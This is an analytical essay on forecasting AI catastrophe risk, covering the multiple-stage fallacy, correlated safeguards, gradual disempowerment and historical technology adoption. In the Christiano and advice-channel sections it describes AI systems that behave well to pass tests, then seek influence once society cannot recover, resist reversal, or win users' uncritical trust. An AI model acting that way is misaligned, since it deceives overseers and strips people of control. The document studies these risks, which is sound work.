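Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that nobody should use this style of reasoning. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from early media scrutiny to the party convention, and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%.

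By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. A forecaster would have needed something like 90% for one stage and 80% for the other to roughly match the markets.

Trump's success does not by itself prove that 2% was a foolish estimate, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The clearer mistake is in the last two stages. A candidate who has survived four rounds that were supposed to eliminate him probably has more support than the forecaster thought, so his chances in the fifth should go up. Yudkowsky thinks people find it very hard to make this adjustment in advance, even when they know the rule. They imagine the candidate winning four rounds without imagining how much those wins would have changed their minds.

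He describes two further errors. One is overlooking alternative routes, which can make a listed step unnecessary. The other comes from people's reluctance to give very high or very low probabilities. Suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and a sceptic breaks it into 20 steps. Each step would need a conditional probability of about 99.5% for the total to be 90%. Most people would feel reckless writing 99.5% twenty times. If they write 95%, which already sounds confident, the total falls to 36%, and a sceptic who wants a smaller number can list more steps.

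Yudkowsky's worst example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman that estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies for later revival, would work. Yudkowsky called the post "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman's reply the same month, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), points out that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. He had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than any other. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

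Kaufman concedes part of the criticism. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. A comment on Yudkowsky's post identifies a subtler problem. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a body would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and popular, which would also make it more likely that somebody would develop the technology for revival. Each later step should then be more likely to succeed than it seemed at the start.

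Kaufman also asks for a track record, since two disputed examples cannot show that a method usually fails. Businesses routinely multiply the chances of each step to predict how many people who see an offer will buy, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. This is a fair defence of the method, but it comes from a field with plenty of data, where a shop can count how many visitors reach each page. Nobody can collect similar data on how often armies lose control of AI systems they have adopted.

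A later wiki entry, also called *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, presents the idea with less certainty, referring to the "purported" fallacy and the "alleged" problem. Multiplication is valid when every step is necessary and every probability takes full account of the steps before it. Merging the steps into one overall guess can also lead to error, because the guess may hide the fact that several separate things have to happen.

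### When one cause breaks several barriers

A dozen people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own figures. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was much too low. The reviewers' estimates were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 possible pairs among the six premises. Reviewers who thought one step likely tended to think the others likely too, even though each estimate was supposed to assume that the earlier steps had already happened.

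The result is only suggestive, because the 15 correlations are far from independent. If they were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only about 0.4% of the time. But each premise appears in five of the pairs, and a single reviewer who is gloomy about everything pushes all 15 correlations upwards. Soares also gave joint figures for several premises, and the calculation divided these evenly between them, which builds in some agreement. The result is also evidence about the reviewers' judgement, and only weak evidence about whether the steps themselves would happen together.

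Suppose that five barriers stand between an AI system and control of a country's power grid: a law, a liability rule, a procurement process, distrust among engineers, and distrust among the public. Each has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.3 to the fifth power, which is 0.24%, or about one in 400.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a shock, such as a war or a race with a rival state. Under the shock each barrier fails 90% of the time. To keep the average at 30%, each must fail about 23.3% of the time when there is no shock, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.233 = 0.3. Within each of the two situations the barriers fail independently. The chance that all five fail is then

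0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.233⁵ ≈ 0.0597

or about 6%, which is 25 times the earlier figure. Somebody who examined the barriers one at a time would notice nothing unusual, since each still fails 30% of the time. Almost all of the danger comes from the one scenario in which they fail together.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster conditions each barrier's chance of failing on the failure of the earlier ones. The first barrier fails 30% of the time. Its failure makes it more likely that a shock is under way, so the chance that the second fails rises to 43%. The chance is 65% for the third, 81% for the fourth, and 87% for the fifth. Multiplied together, these also come to 6%, whereas the first calculation wrongly used 30% for all five barriers.

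| Barriers, each failing 30% of the time on average | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Five, independent | 0.24% |
| Five, all exposed to the same shock | 6.0% |
| Ten, all exposed to the same shock | 3.5% |
| Five, of which one is unaffected by the shock | 2.0% |

Adding five more barriers of the same kind helps less than making one of the original five able to withstand the shock. So a long list of reasons why people will be slow to adopt AI is weaker evidence of safety than it looks if a war or a commercial panic would remove most of them. The numbers here are invented, and a real shock might be rarer or leave more barriers in place. But anyone who relies on several barriers has to say what would make them fail together and how likely that is.

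### Many routes and many actors

Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning all six of its premises have to be true, so its total probability can't be higher than that of its least likely premise. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, and the total is at least the probability of the most likely condition. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* treats both as simplifications, because a real disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C alone is.

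That mixed form suits adoption barriers well. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe through wide adoption, which needs public trust and legal approval, and a 3% chance of one that begins inside an AI company and needs neither. The total is about 4%. If public distrust halves the first risk, the total falls only to about 3.5%, and if distrust eliminates that risk, the total is still 3%.

Soares makes the best-known disjunctive case. He puts the chance of ruin from advanced AI in our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that survival requires a long string of successes, and that people misunderstand him when they think he expects a long string of unlucky events. At least one leading developer must have a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Its researchers must notice every lethal problem before it kills anyone, its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one,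 and nobody must leak the technology to less careful rivals. In his model, failing to meet any one of these conditions leads to ruin.

This argument has the same weakness as the sceptic's list of steps. Suppose survival requires 20 things to go right and the true chance of each, given the others, is 99.5%. Survival is then about 90% likely. A pessimist who is unwilling to go above 95% for any step will calculate a 36% chance of survival and a 64% chance of catastrophe. These are the figures from the earlier example, with survival and catastrophe swapped. Adding up the chances of separate routes to disaster can also mislead, because it counts twice any world in which two of the routes are open. The chance of A or B is the chance of A plus the chance of B, minus the chance of both.

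Soares knows that his requirements are correlated. A society competent enough to meet one of them is more likely to meet the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the separate chances multiplied together. He accepts that adding more requirements could not push his estimate below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, but he thinks that chance is low, and cites the American government's response to COVID-19. His case therefore depends mostly on a single judgement about how well institutions work, and less on the length of the list than it appears to. That judgement is close to the question that divides him from believers in adoption barriers.

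The number of actors matters as well as the number of steps. Suppose 100 companies and armies each have an independent 2% chance of giving an AI agent control of a dangerous system with no reliable way to stop the agent. The chance that none does is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one does is about 87%. This is the arithmetic behind the claim that the fastest adopters decide the outcome.

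If barriers stop half the actors completely, the figure falls from 87% to 64%. If all 100 remain, getting it below 5% would require each to be cautious enough to cut its chance by a factor of about 40, to roughly 1 in 2,000.

Assuming independence again affects the result a great deal, but this time it makes the risk look larger. If all 100 actors would follow the same order or copy the same example, so that either all cross the line or none do, the chance that at least one crosses is only 2%. In a middle case, there is a 10% chance of an arms race, and each actor has a 20% chance of crossing the line if it happens and no chance otherwise. Each actor's overall risk is still 2%, but the chance that at least one crosses is about 10%. A common cause therefore raises the chance that every barrier fails and lowers the chance that at least one actor crosses the line. Nobody can tell which effect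 is larger without knowing whether the catastrophe needs many failures or just one.

Even after the line is crossed, the agent would still have to do something harmful and people would have to fail to contain it, so the 87% must be multiplied by the chances of those later steps. The risk from any one actor can be small and depend on several steps all happening, while the risk from all actors together is large.

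Time has a similar effect. A barrier with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 40% chance of failing within 50 years. Eli Lifland makes a related objection to Carlsmith's framing in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks it focuses attention on avoiding a catastrophe, when people should be asking how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, and that this may bias estimates downwards. This is a serious point for adoption barriers, because a barrier may hold until 2070 without reducing the danger after that.

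### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four main ways humanity might survive AI. In a technical plateau, science never produces AI powerful enough to be a threat. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would produce it. If neither plateau happens, the AI's goals may still give it no reason to destroy us (alignment). If alignment fails too, people may be able to detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight).

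Each of the four layers offers protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. Catastrophe therefore again requires several steps, each of which is the failure of one layer. Cappelen and colleagues calculate its probability by multiplying together the chance that each layer fails, given that the previous ones have failed.

| Chance that each layer works, given that earlier ones failed | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
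|---|---|
| 90% for all four | 0.01% |
| 50% for all four | 6.25% |
| 10% for all four | 65.6% |
| Technical plateau 5%, cultural plateau 30%, alignment 20%, oversight 10% | 47.9% |

The optimist in the first row and the pessimist in the third differ by a factor of nine on each layer, and by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. The paper mistakenly applies this factor to the chance of survival, which is 99.99% for the optimist and about 34% for the pessimist. Cappelen and colleagues think nobody is justified in being as confident as the optimist, and that more moderate views imply a risk of at least 5%. On their figures, even someone who sees an 80% chance of at least one of the two plateaus must believe that alignment or oversight would work at least 75% of the time to keep the risk under 5%.

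Under the paper's method, optimists have to say which protection they are relying on. But the 5% is open to Yudkowsky's objection about middling probabilities, because it is close to the result in the 50% row, and people choose 50% when they have no idea. If the paper had divided the same protections into eight layers and given each 50%, the risk would have been 0.4%.

The cultural plateau is the strongest form of human reluctance because its ban stops developers as well as users. It is also much harder to achieve than slow adoption. People can each decline to use a chatbot without coordinating, but a ban requires governments to agree that the danger is real, give up large benefits, and trust their rivals to do the same. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race in which each party keeps the rewards of going ahead but shares the risks with everyone. They expect a ban to become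 even harder as AI becomes part of people's work and daily lives.

Part of their pessimism comes from the time frame, which is a few thousand years. Few human prohibitions have lasted that long. A ban that needed to hold for only 20 years, while researchers worked on alignment, would be much more likely to succeed.

The four layers may also fail for the same reason. A race between two states could prevent a ban, hurry developers past alignment problems and discourage anyone from switching off a useful system. Cappelen and colleagues recognise that survival depends on whether the layers fail independently, and their conditional probabilities can in principle account for a shared cause. But those probabilities are hard to choose. Someone who gives oversight a 50% chance of working has to mean 50% in a world that has already failed to ban dangerous AI or align it, and such a world is probably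 not good at oversight.

One safeguard can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a powerful AI system in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety device had not stopped it. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same device and destroys humanity. They want near-accidents used to build support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes how restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies could prevent misuse but could also concentrate power, and the remedy for that is to distribute AI more widely. A barrier that keeps AI out of most people's hands therefore reduces some risks and may increase others, so we can't simply multiply the chances across a list of barriers as if each one reduced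 every risk.

### Why the forecasters disagree

Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, have also estimated the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports the results of the project, which the forecasting company Good Judgment ran and Open Philanthropy paid for. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith had to the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones to the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Their overall estimate was 1%.

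They gave a 90% chance to strong incentives, so their optimism did not come from a belief that nobody would want these systems. They differed most from Carlsmith, in proportion, on whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity. They gave this 5%, and he had given it 40%. That premise is about whether people could contain a failure after deployment, which is a different protection from reluctance to adopt.

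The project's forecasts also provide a small test of the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' median figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked for the total directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the original report, gave six figures that multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In both cases the product is lower than the direct estimate, as Yudkowsky would predict. Some of the difference could have other causes, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products, and a direct estimate can include routes that the premises leave out.

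Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. He found their written arguments unpersuasive, and he doubts that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to questions about 2070. He also regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, for which a forecasting record is little help.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, was an earlier and larger comparison. Superforecasters gave a median chance of 2.1% that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while specialists gave 12%. The organisers wanted the two groups to persuade each other, but the groups mostly failed to. One participant later wrote that there was hardly any arguing in their part of the tournament, and that most superforecasters there did not engage deeply with the arguments. If so, the lasting disagreement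 is weaker evidence that people heard the arguments and rejected them.

The institute then studied the disagreement and published the results in 2024. It brought together 22 people, some worried and some sceptical, and asked them to find questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side changed its estimate much. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

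The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a collapse in population or very low well-being. The sceptics then gave 30% and the worried group 40%. The wider definition explains some of this convergence, and the longer period probably does too. Many of the sceptics seem to have expected a long delay more than permanent safety. All these forecasts are at least two years old and were made before AI agents did much of the work at AI companies. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil's estimates from November 2026 are newer, but they come from only two people and concern an intelligence explosion, which is a different event.

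## The argument that people would adopt dangerous AI willingly

Habit and the need for social approval slow the spread of AI only while most people don't use it. In an office that has used an AI system for two years, staff tend to keep using it out of habit, and new staff who want to fit in will use it too. Some writers therefore expect ordinary human tendencies to lead societies towards a catastrophe.

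*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small advances in AI, with no sudden takeover, until the loss is effectively irreversible. A version appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report an experiment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats this as the baseline outcome even if developers solve alignment. He expects people to voluntarily give AI systems more and more power, and thinks humans are unlikely to survive the result for long.

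People are willing only in a limited sense. A firm automates its accounts to save money, and a minister lets AI draft a law to finish sooner, but neither has chosen the combined outcome of all such decisions.

### Why institutions serve people, and how AI could change that

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A car maker has to pay wages that attract workers, who then spend the money on things they want. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and if it turns against all of them, they may stop paying, stop working or refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture depends on people to pass it on, so a belief that made its followers stop working or eating would tend to die out with them.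 Tom Davidson, who criticises much of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts this last point.

AI that does the same work more cheaply would remove the need for people. Firms could then produce without workers, and governments could fund themselves with taxes from AI companies and keep order with automated police. AI systems could make most of what people read and watch. Institutions have always needed people, so nobody knows how they would behave without that need. The nearest precedent is the resource curse, the tendency of countries that get most of their wealth from oil or minerals to have poor institutions and high inequality. Norway has plenty of oil and is well governed, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. If that explains the difference, the outcome depends on how strong a country's institutions are before AI replaces its workers.

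Competition pushes institutions to let AI make decisions. A company whose managers approve every decision has to pay the managers and wait for them, while a rival that lets AI decide does neither. Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, but training a person takes years. Regulators adapt more slowly than the technology changes. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace. If students avoid accountancy because they think it has no future, firms will run short of accountants and have to automate sooner.

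All of this can begin without fully autonomous AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams outcompete others by being faster and cheaper while their work drifts away from what people value, important parts of the economy and culture will also drift away from what people value.

Changes in one sphere can speed up changes in the others. An AI company that grows rich can lobby for laws that permit more automation, which leaves workers with less money and bargaining power. People in a culture full of AI-made material may come to see this as normal. Fixing a problem in one sphere can also shift the burden to another. If wages disappear and the state pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, people's livelihoods depend entirely on the state remaining willing to pay. In the discussion below Davidson's critique,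 one commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf points out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

### Christiano's slow failure

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages on him and see which one works. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because it has no quick way to measure whether it succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't.

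A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safe. At first this might prevent more crime, but eventually the most effective way to meet those goals could be to hide the force's failures and discourage people from complaining. For a while citizens would notice and choose better measures. As the system grew more complex, however, they would need AI to find its faults, and that AI would also be working towards something easy to measure.

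In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there would probably be no single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and experts would reasonably disagree about whether the changes were good. Ordinary voters might sense a problem and support reform without knowing what to reform. Some countries might slow down, but they would then fall behind economically and militarily.

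His second scenario, "going out with a bang", adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Behaving well is a good way for such a system to gain influence, so it would do useful work and pass its tests. It would stop behaving well once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano expects that point to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. People may get little warning. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into acting.

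The bang scenario requires AI systems with goals their developers did not intend, but the whimper scenario could happen with systems that do exactly what they are rewarded for. In both scenarios people adopt the systems because they are useful, so greater reliability would both weaken people's resistance and raise the stakes.

### An office that approves applications

Imagine a city office that decides 480 housing benefit applications a day. Its 24 reviewers each handle 20 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 24 minutes for each. The office buys an AI system that summarises every application and drafts a decision.

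The reviewers find that the drafts are usually right, and they take 12 minutes to check each one. When half the reviewers retire or move on, the office doesn't replace them. The drafts improve and more people leave, until one reviewer signs all 480 decisions, with one minute for each, which is enough to read the summary but not the file. The city council eventually notices that the reviewer almost never changes anything and lets the AI system decide.

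| Stage | Reviewers | Time per case | Who could still refuse | What refusing would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 24 minutes | Managers, by not buying the system | The savings they hoped for |
| AI drafts | 12 | 12 minutes | A reviewer, by deciding a case afresh | One other case waits |
| Routine sign-off | 1 | 1 minute | The reviewer, by reading the whole file | 23 other cases wait |
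| AI decides | 0 | None | An applicant who appeals, a court, or the council | Up to 24 new reviewers, if anyone can train them |

No stage looks reckless, because managers can point to shorter queues and good results from the stage before. Refusal remains possible, but it becomes more expensive, and the power to refuse passes from people who see every case to people who see very few. A law requiring a human decision would have blocked only the final stage. It would not have prevented the change from 24 minutes to one, because the last reviewer still signs everything.

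The last reviewer could make better use of her day by letting the system decide and fully examining 20 cases chosen at random. If the system gets 1% of cases wrong, it makes about five mistakes a day, and she would find one roughly every five days. That helps few applicants directly. But over a year of 250 working days she would check 5,000 cases and find about 50 mistakes, enough for her to tell the council how often the system errs and whether it is getting worse. Signing off each case after a minute would not provide this information. Random checks work only if the reviewer knows the rules well enough to recognise a wrong decision, and a successor who has only ever read AI drafts may not.

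One such office is not a catastrophe, because the next city can do things differently and lend its staff if this one changes its mind. The argument holds only if the same thing happens in tax offices, banks, courts and armies at about the same time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes this wider change in an imagined 2049. Institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck, and each time they bypass it, people become less able to exercise it. In the end people still vote and hold office, but they lack the expertise and standing to contest what the AI systems decide.

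### When going back becomes impossible

A change can be expensive to reverse without being permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers people permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence *and* have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or a temporary handover does not meet this test. The benefits office does not meet it even at the last stage, because the council can still hire and train reviewers, however slowly.

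In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano described how people might lose the means to restore their influence. He imagined a society that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the system would be powerful enough to stop them from trying. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI system and would oppose a reversal.

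That is a much stronger condition than habit or expense, because it assumes that the AI systems, or institutions relying on them and acting on their behalf, would resist. The office example shows how people could lose the ability to do a job, but it doesn't show that anyone would stop them from learning it again.

### Could people withdraw or legislate?

Individuals can most effectively refuse AI in private use, where they have plenty of alternatives but refusal matters least. A person who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, but a housing applicant cannot choose another benefits office, and a firm that gives up AI may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Collective resistance is a more promising safeguard.

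Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, for portraying the public as onlookers. He points out that they include feedback loops that make things worse but none that would slow the process. He expects people who lose jobs or autonomy to organise, as Hollywood's writers did when they went on strike for rules on AI. Outcomes may also differ between countries because of the European Union's labour protections, China's tight political control and America's lighter regulation. Jedlička thinks fear of a coming breakthrough could change the course of AI before the breakthrough arrives, and he calls this a social singularity.

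This is a good criticism of any scenario that simply extends current trends, but it is less reassuring as a forecast. Jedlička grants that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, that an uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. The social forces he describes can also favour AI. Workers whose livelihoods depend on AI companies might defend them, and so might people attached to AI companions.

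Voters have another advantage over individual users, because a law binds everyone and can stop careful firms from losing to careless ones. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on this when it defends a proposed form of corporation for AI agents against worries about disempowerment, arguing that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may keep these rights, but doubt that the rights will give them as much influence. Politicians may come to depend on AI systems for advice on what laws to pass, how to write them, and what existing laws mean.

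Legislation is most likely to work if it is passed early and protects people's ability to judge, rather than only requiring their signatures. If the council required ten minutes of human attention for every application, the office would need at least ten reviewers, who would keep their skills and could train others. The rule would also cost ten salaries, and a council under financial pressure might repeal it.

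### Would trustworthy AI advisers warn us?

Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment could reach everyone if developers had solved alignment. Even if nobody earned wages, humans would still own the companies and the machines, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. The few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would have truthful, highly capable AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose power, and strong reasons to make a deal with one another. A slow process would also give people time to study it and respond. Davidson finds it much more likely that most people would lose power to a small human elite. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with alignment solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

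He also questions whether a handover would be bad. Human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent, and he thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI systems that were truly aligned.

Kulveit replied that owning property or holding office does not guarantee control. Property is worth something only while a state enforces the owner's rights. British kings once had a real say over customs revenue and could spend it, but today's tax authority collects in the king's name and he has little say. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, and its human leaders might end up signing whatever it produced. Another participant objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and James II was overthrown. If humans lost control in a similar way, they would have plenty of warning, although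 they might still lose.

Good advice also helps only if people listen to it, and political leaders already appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. In making the best case against his own view, Davidson imagined companies selling flattering AI because customers preferred it, and dropping truthful AI because it made the companies look bad. He found the case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought these pressures were unlikely to produce such large changes. One reply to Davidson adds that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for leaving an AI system in charge afterward.

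*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI system that can only talk can still become powerful, gaining influence as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. If a developer checked before launch only that no single answer could do much harm, the check would miss this danger, because the user's trust grows over months of use and is shaped by the system's own answers. A trustworthy adviser would protect its user, but the user would need a way to tell it from an untrustworthy one that had also been right for months.

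### Supervision as human work

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different reason to expect that people will stay in charge. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Work has changed this much before. Most jobs were manual before the Industrial Revolution, and many factory workers now monitor machines, check quality and deal with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies will always be tempted to remove people from the process, but expect the cost of errors to discourage them from going too far.

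The benefits office is a hard case for this prediction. When its system wrongly refuses an application, the applicant loses the money and the office may never hear about the mistake. A bank whose AI system sends money to the wrong account finds out quickly and pays for the error itself, so it has a reason to employ supervisors. Organisations can be expected to pay for supervision where their mistakes are visible and costly to them. Elsewhere, regulators would have to require it. Christiano's scenario is mostly about mistakes that go unnoticed because the usual measures look good.

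### Which premises evidence could overturn

Most of the argument's premises are empirical. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking them by measuring, for example, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular culture they produce, and how complex legislation has become. Usage records for AI agents already measure some delegation, and experiments on over-reliance test whether people keep checking AI output.

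| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work | States or firms that stop needing their people's work but go on serving them as well as before |
| AI will remove most of that need | Labour's share of income holds steady for years while AI becomes able to do most jobs |
| Competition rewards those who delegate more | Organisations that keep substantial human review do as well as rivals that drop it |
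| Losses in one sphere speed up losses in the others | Job losses regularly lead to laws that restore workers' income and influence |
| Reversal eventually becomes impossible | Organisations that rely heavily on AI regularly take decisions back at a bearable cost |

A further premise is partly a value judgement, which measurement cannot settle. If a few hundred people kept control of AI and everyone else lived comfortably but without any influence, some would say humanity had lost control of its future, and others would call the situation an extreme form of oligarchy.

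The absence of public alarm is poor evidence either way, because people would be prosperous and calm for a long time both in Christiano's scenario and in a future where nothing goes wrong. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small losses of human control until they had already given up their authority, and that researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

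Reversal is easier to test than most of this. Once a year, the benefits office could switch off its AI system for a week and decide applications by hand. If the queue grew but the decisions remained sound, the city would know roughly how much delay going back would cause. If none of the remaining staff could decide a case, the council would find out while it could still hire people with that experience.

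## How habit and public acceptance affected earlier technologies

Earlier technologies provide a rough test of how long adoption barriers last, because historians know when each one first worked, when most people were using it, and often what delayed it. Several took decades to spread. Fear and habit caused less of the delay than popular accounts suggest, and they did little to restrain technologies that a few governments or companies could adopt on their own.

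### Factories and telephone exchanges

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

The main obstacle to electrification was the factories that owners already had. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners whose shafts still worked would have lost money by scrapping them, so many just added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting and left the building and the order of work unchanged. The large gains came only when every machine had its own motor. Builders no longer had to brace the walls to carry heavy shafts, so they could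 put up lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could arrange the machines in the order the work required and alter one department without stopping the rest.

The output of American factories, relative to the labour and capital they used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. By then regional power companies had cut the real price of electricity, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had helped push industrial wages, relative to other prices, 50 to 70% above their level a decade earlier. Owners who had been right to keep their old plant in 1905 now had good reason to replace it, and they had no fear of electric motors to overcome. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David used the same history to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s, though he warned against taking the parallel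 too literally.

AT&T took even longer to automate its telephone exchanges, as *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes. Automatic call switching dates from 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators, on an island off California, in 1978. The company had plenty of capital, made its own equipment, and knew by the 1900s that manual switchboards could not cope with large cities. But its billing, prices, equipment and customer service had all developed around its operators, who made up more than half its workforce by the 1920s, so AT&T had to change those too. Small rural exchanges also had little to gain from automation, because connecting calls by hand becomes very difficult only when there are many subscribers.

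Other technologies needed no such reorganisation and spread quickly. Farmers could plant hybrid seed corn without changing much else, and they adopted it quickly wherever it suited local conditions. Vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century and required little change in medical practice. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that a task is harder to automate the more it interacts with other tasks. AI applications differ in the same way. A bank can add AI fraud detection to its existing payment system, but a retailer that wants to send customers goods before they order them has to redesign the whole business.

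### Lifts and driverless cars

Writers on automation often use the passenger lift to show how fear can hold a technology back. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), an American public radio story, reports that lifts without operators existed by 1900, but passengers walked straight back out of them. In 1945, a strike by New York's lift operators kept one and a half million office workers from their offices. Building owners demanded a change, and manufacturers won passengers over with advertisements, a soothing recorded voice and a red stop button.

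Early operatorless lifts were much less capable than this story implies. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, traces them to the 1890s, when they served private houses and small apartment blocks. They answered one call at a time and stopped level with the floor only if they ran slowly, and passengers had to open and shut the doors themselves. In 1925 engineers at the manufacturer Otis applied for patents on a system that coordinated several lifts and collected everyone travelling in the same direction. Even then, according to Gray, owners typically did not install the operatorless version in busy buildings. It would have saved them money, since an Otis employee calculated in 1927 that operators for two lifts running day and night cost about $4,000 a year. U.S. Census Bureau figures show about 13,000 lift operators in 1900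 and 97,000 in 1950.

In *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, Miller (2026) counts 25 years between the first automatic elevator and the first office tower that relied on one. He admits he once repeated the popular story, but he now credits four ordinary factors, not the strike, with ending the delay.

Passengers' fear did matter once automatic lifts were technically ready. In 1954 *The New Yorker* reported that operators would keep running many new automatic lifts until owners thought their tenants "brave enough to do their own button pushing" (quoted by Gray in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*). Westinghouse introduced a talking lift that year to reassure passengers, and Otis followed in 1955. Operators also resisted automatic lifts. A 1953 clipping in the Pessimists Archive describes a campaign against them by a Chicago union with 4,000 members.

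These barriers did not last long. The number of elevator operators nationwide fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. It fell faster in New York, from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963 by their union president's estimate, although Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* mentions young women who still refused to board an empty car. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reports the economist James Bessen's finding that elevator operator was the only one of 270 occupations in the 1950 census that automation later eliminated.

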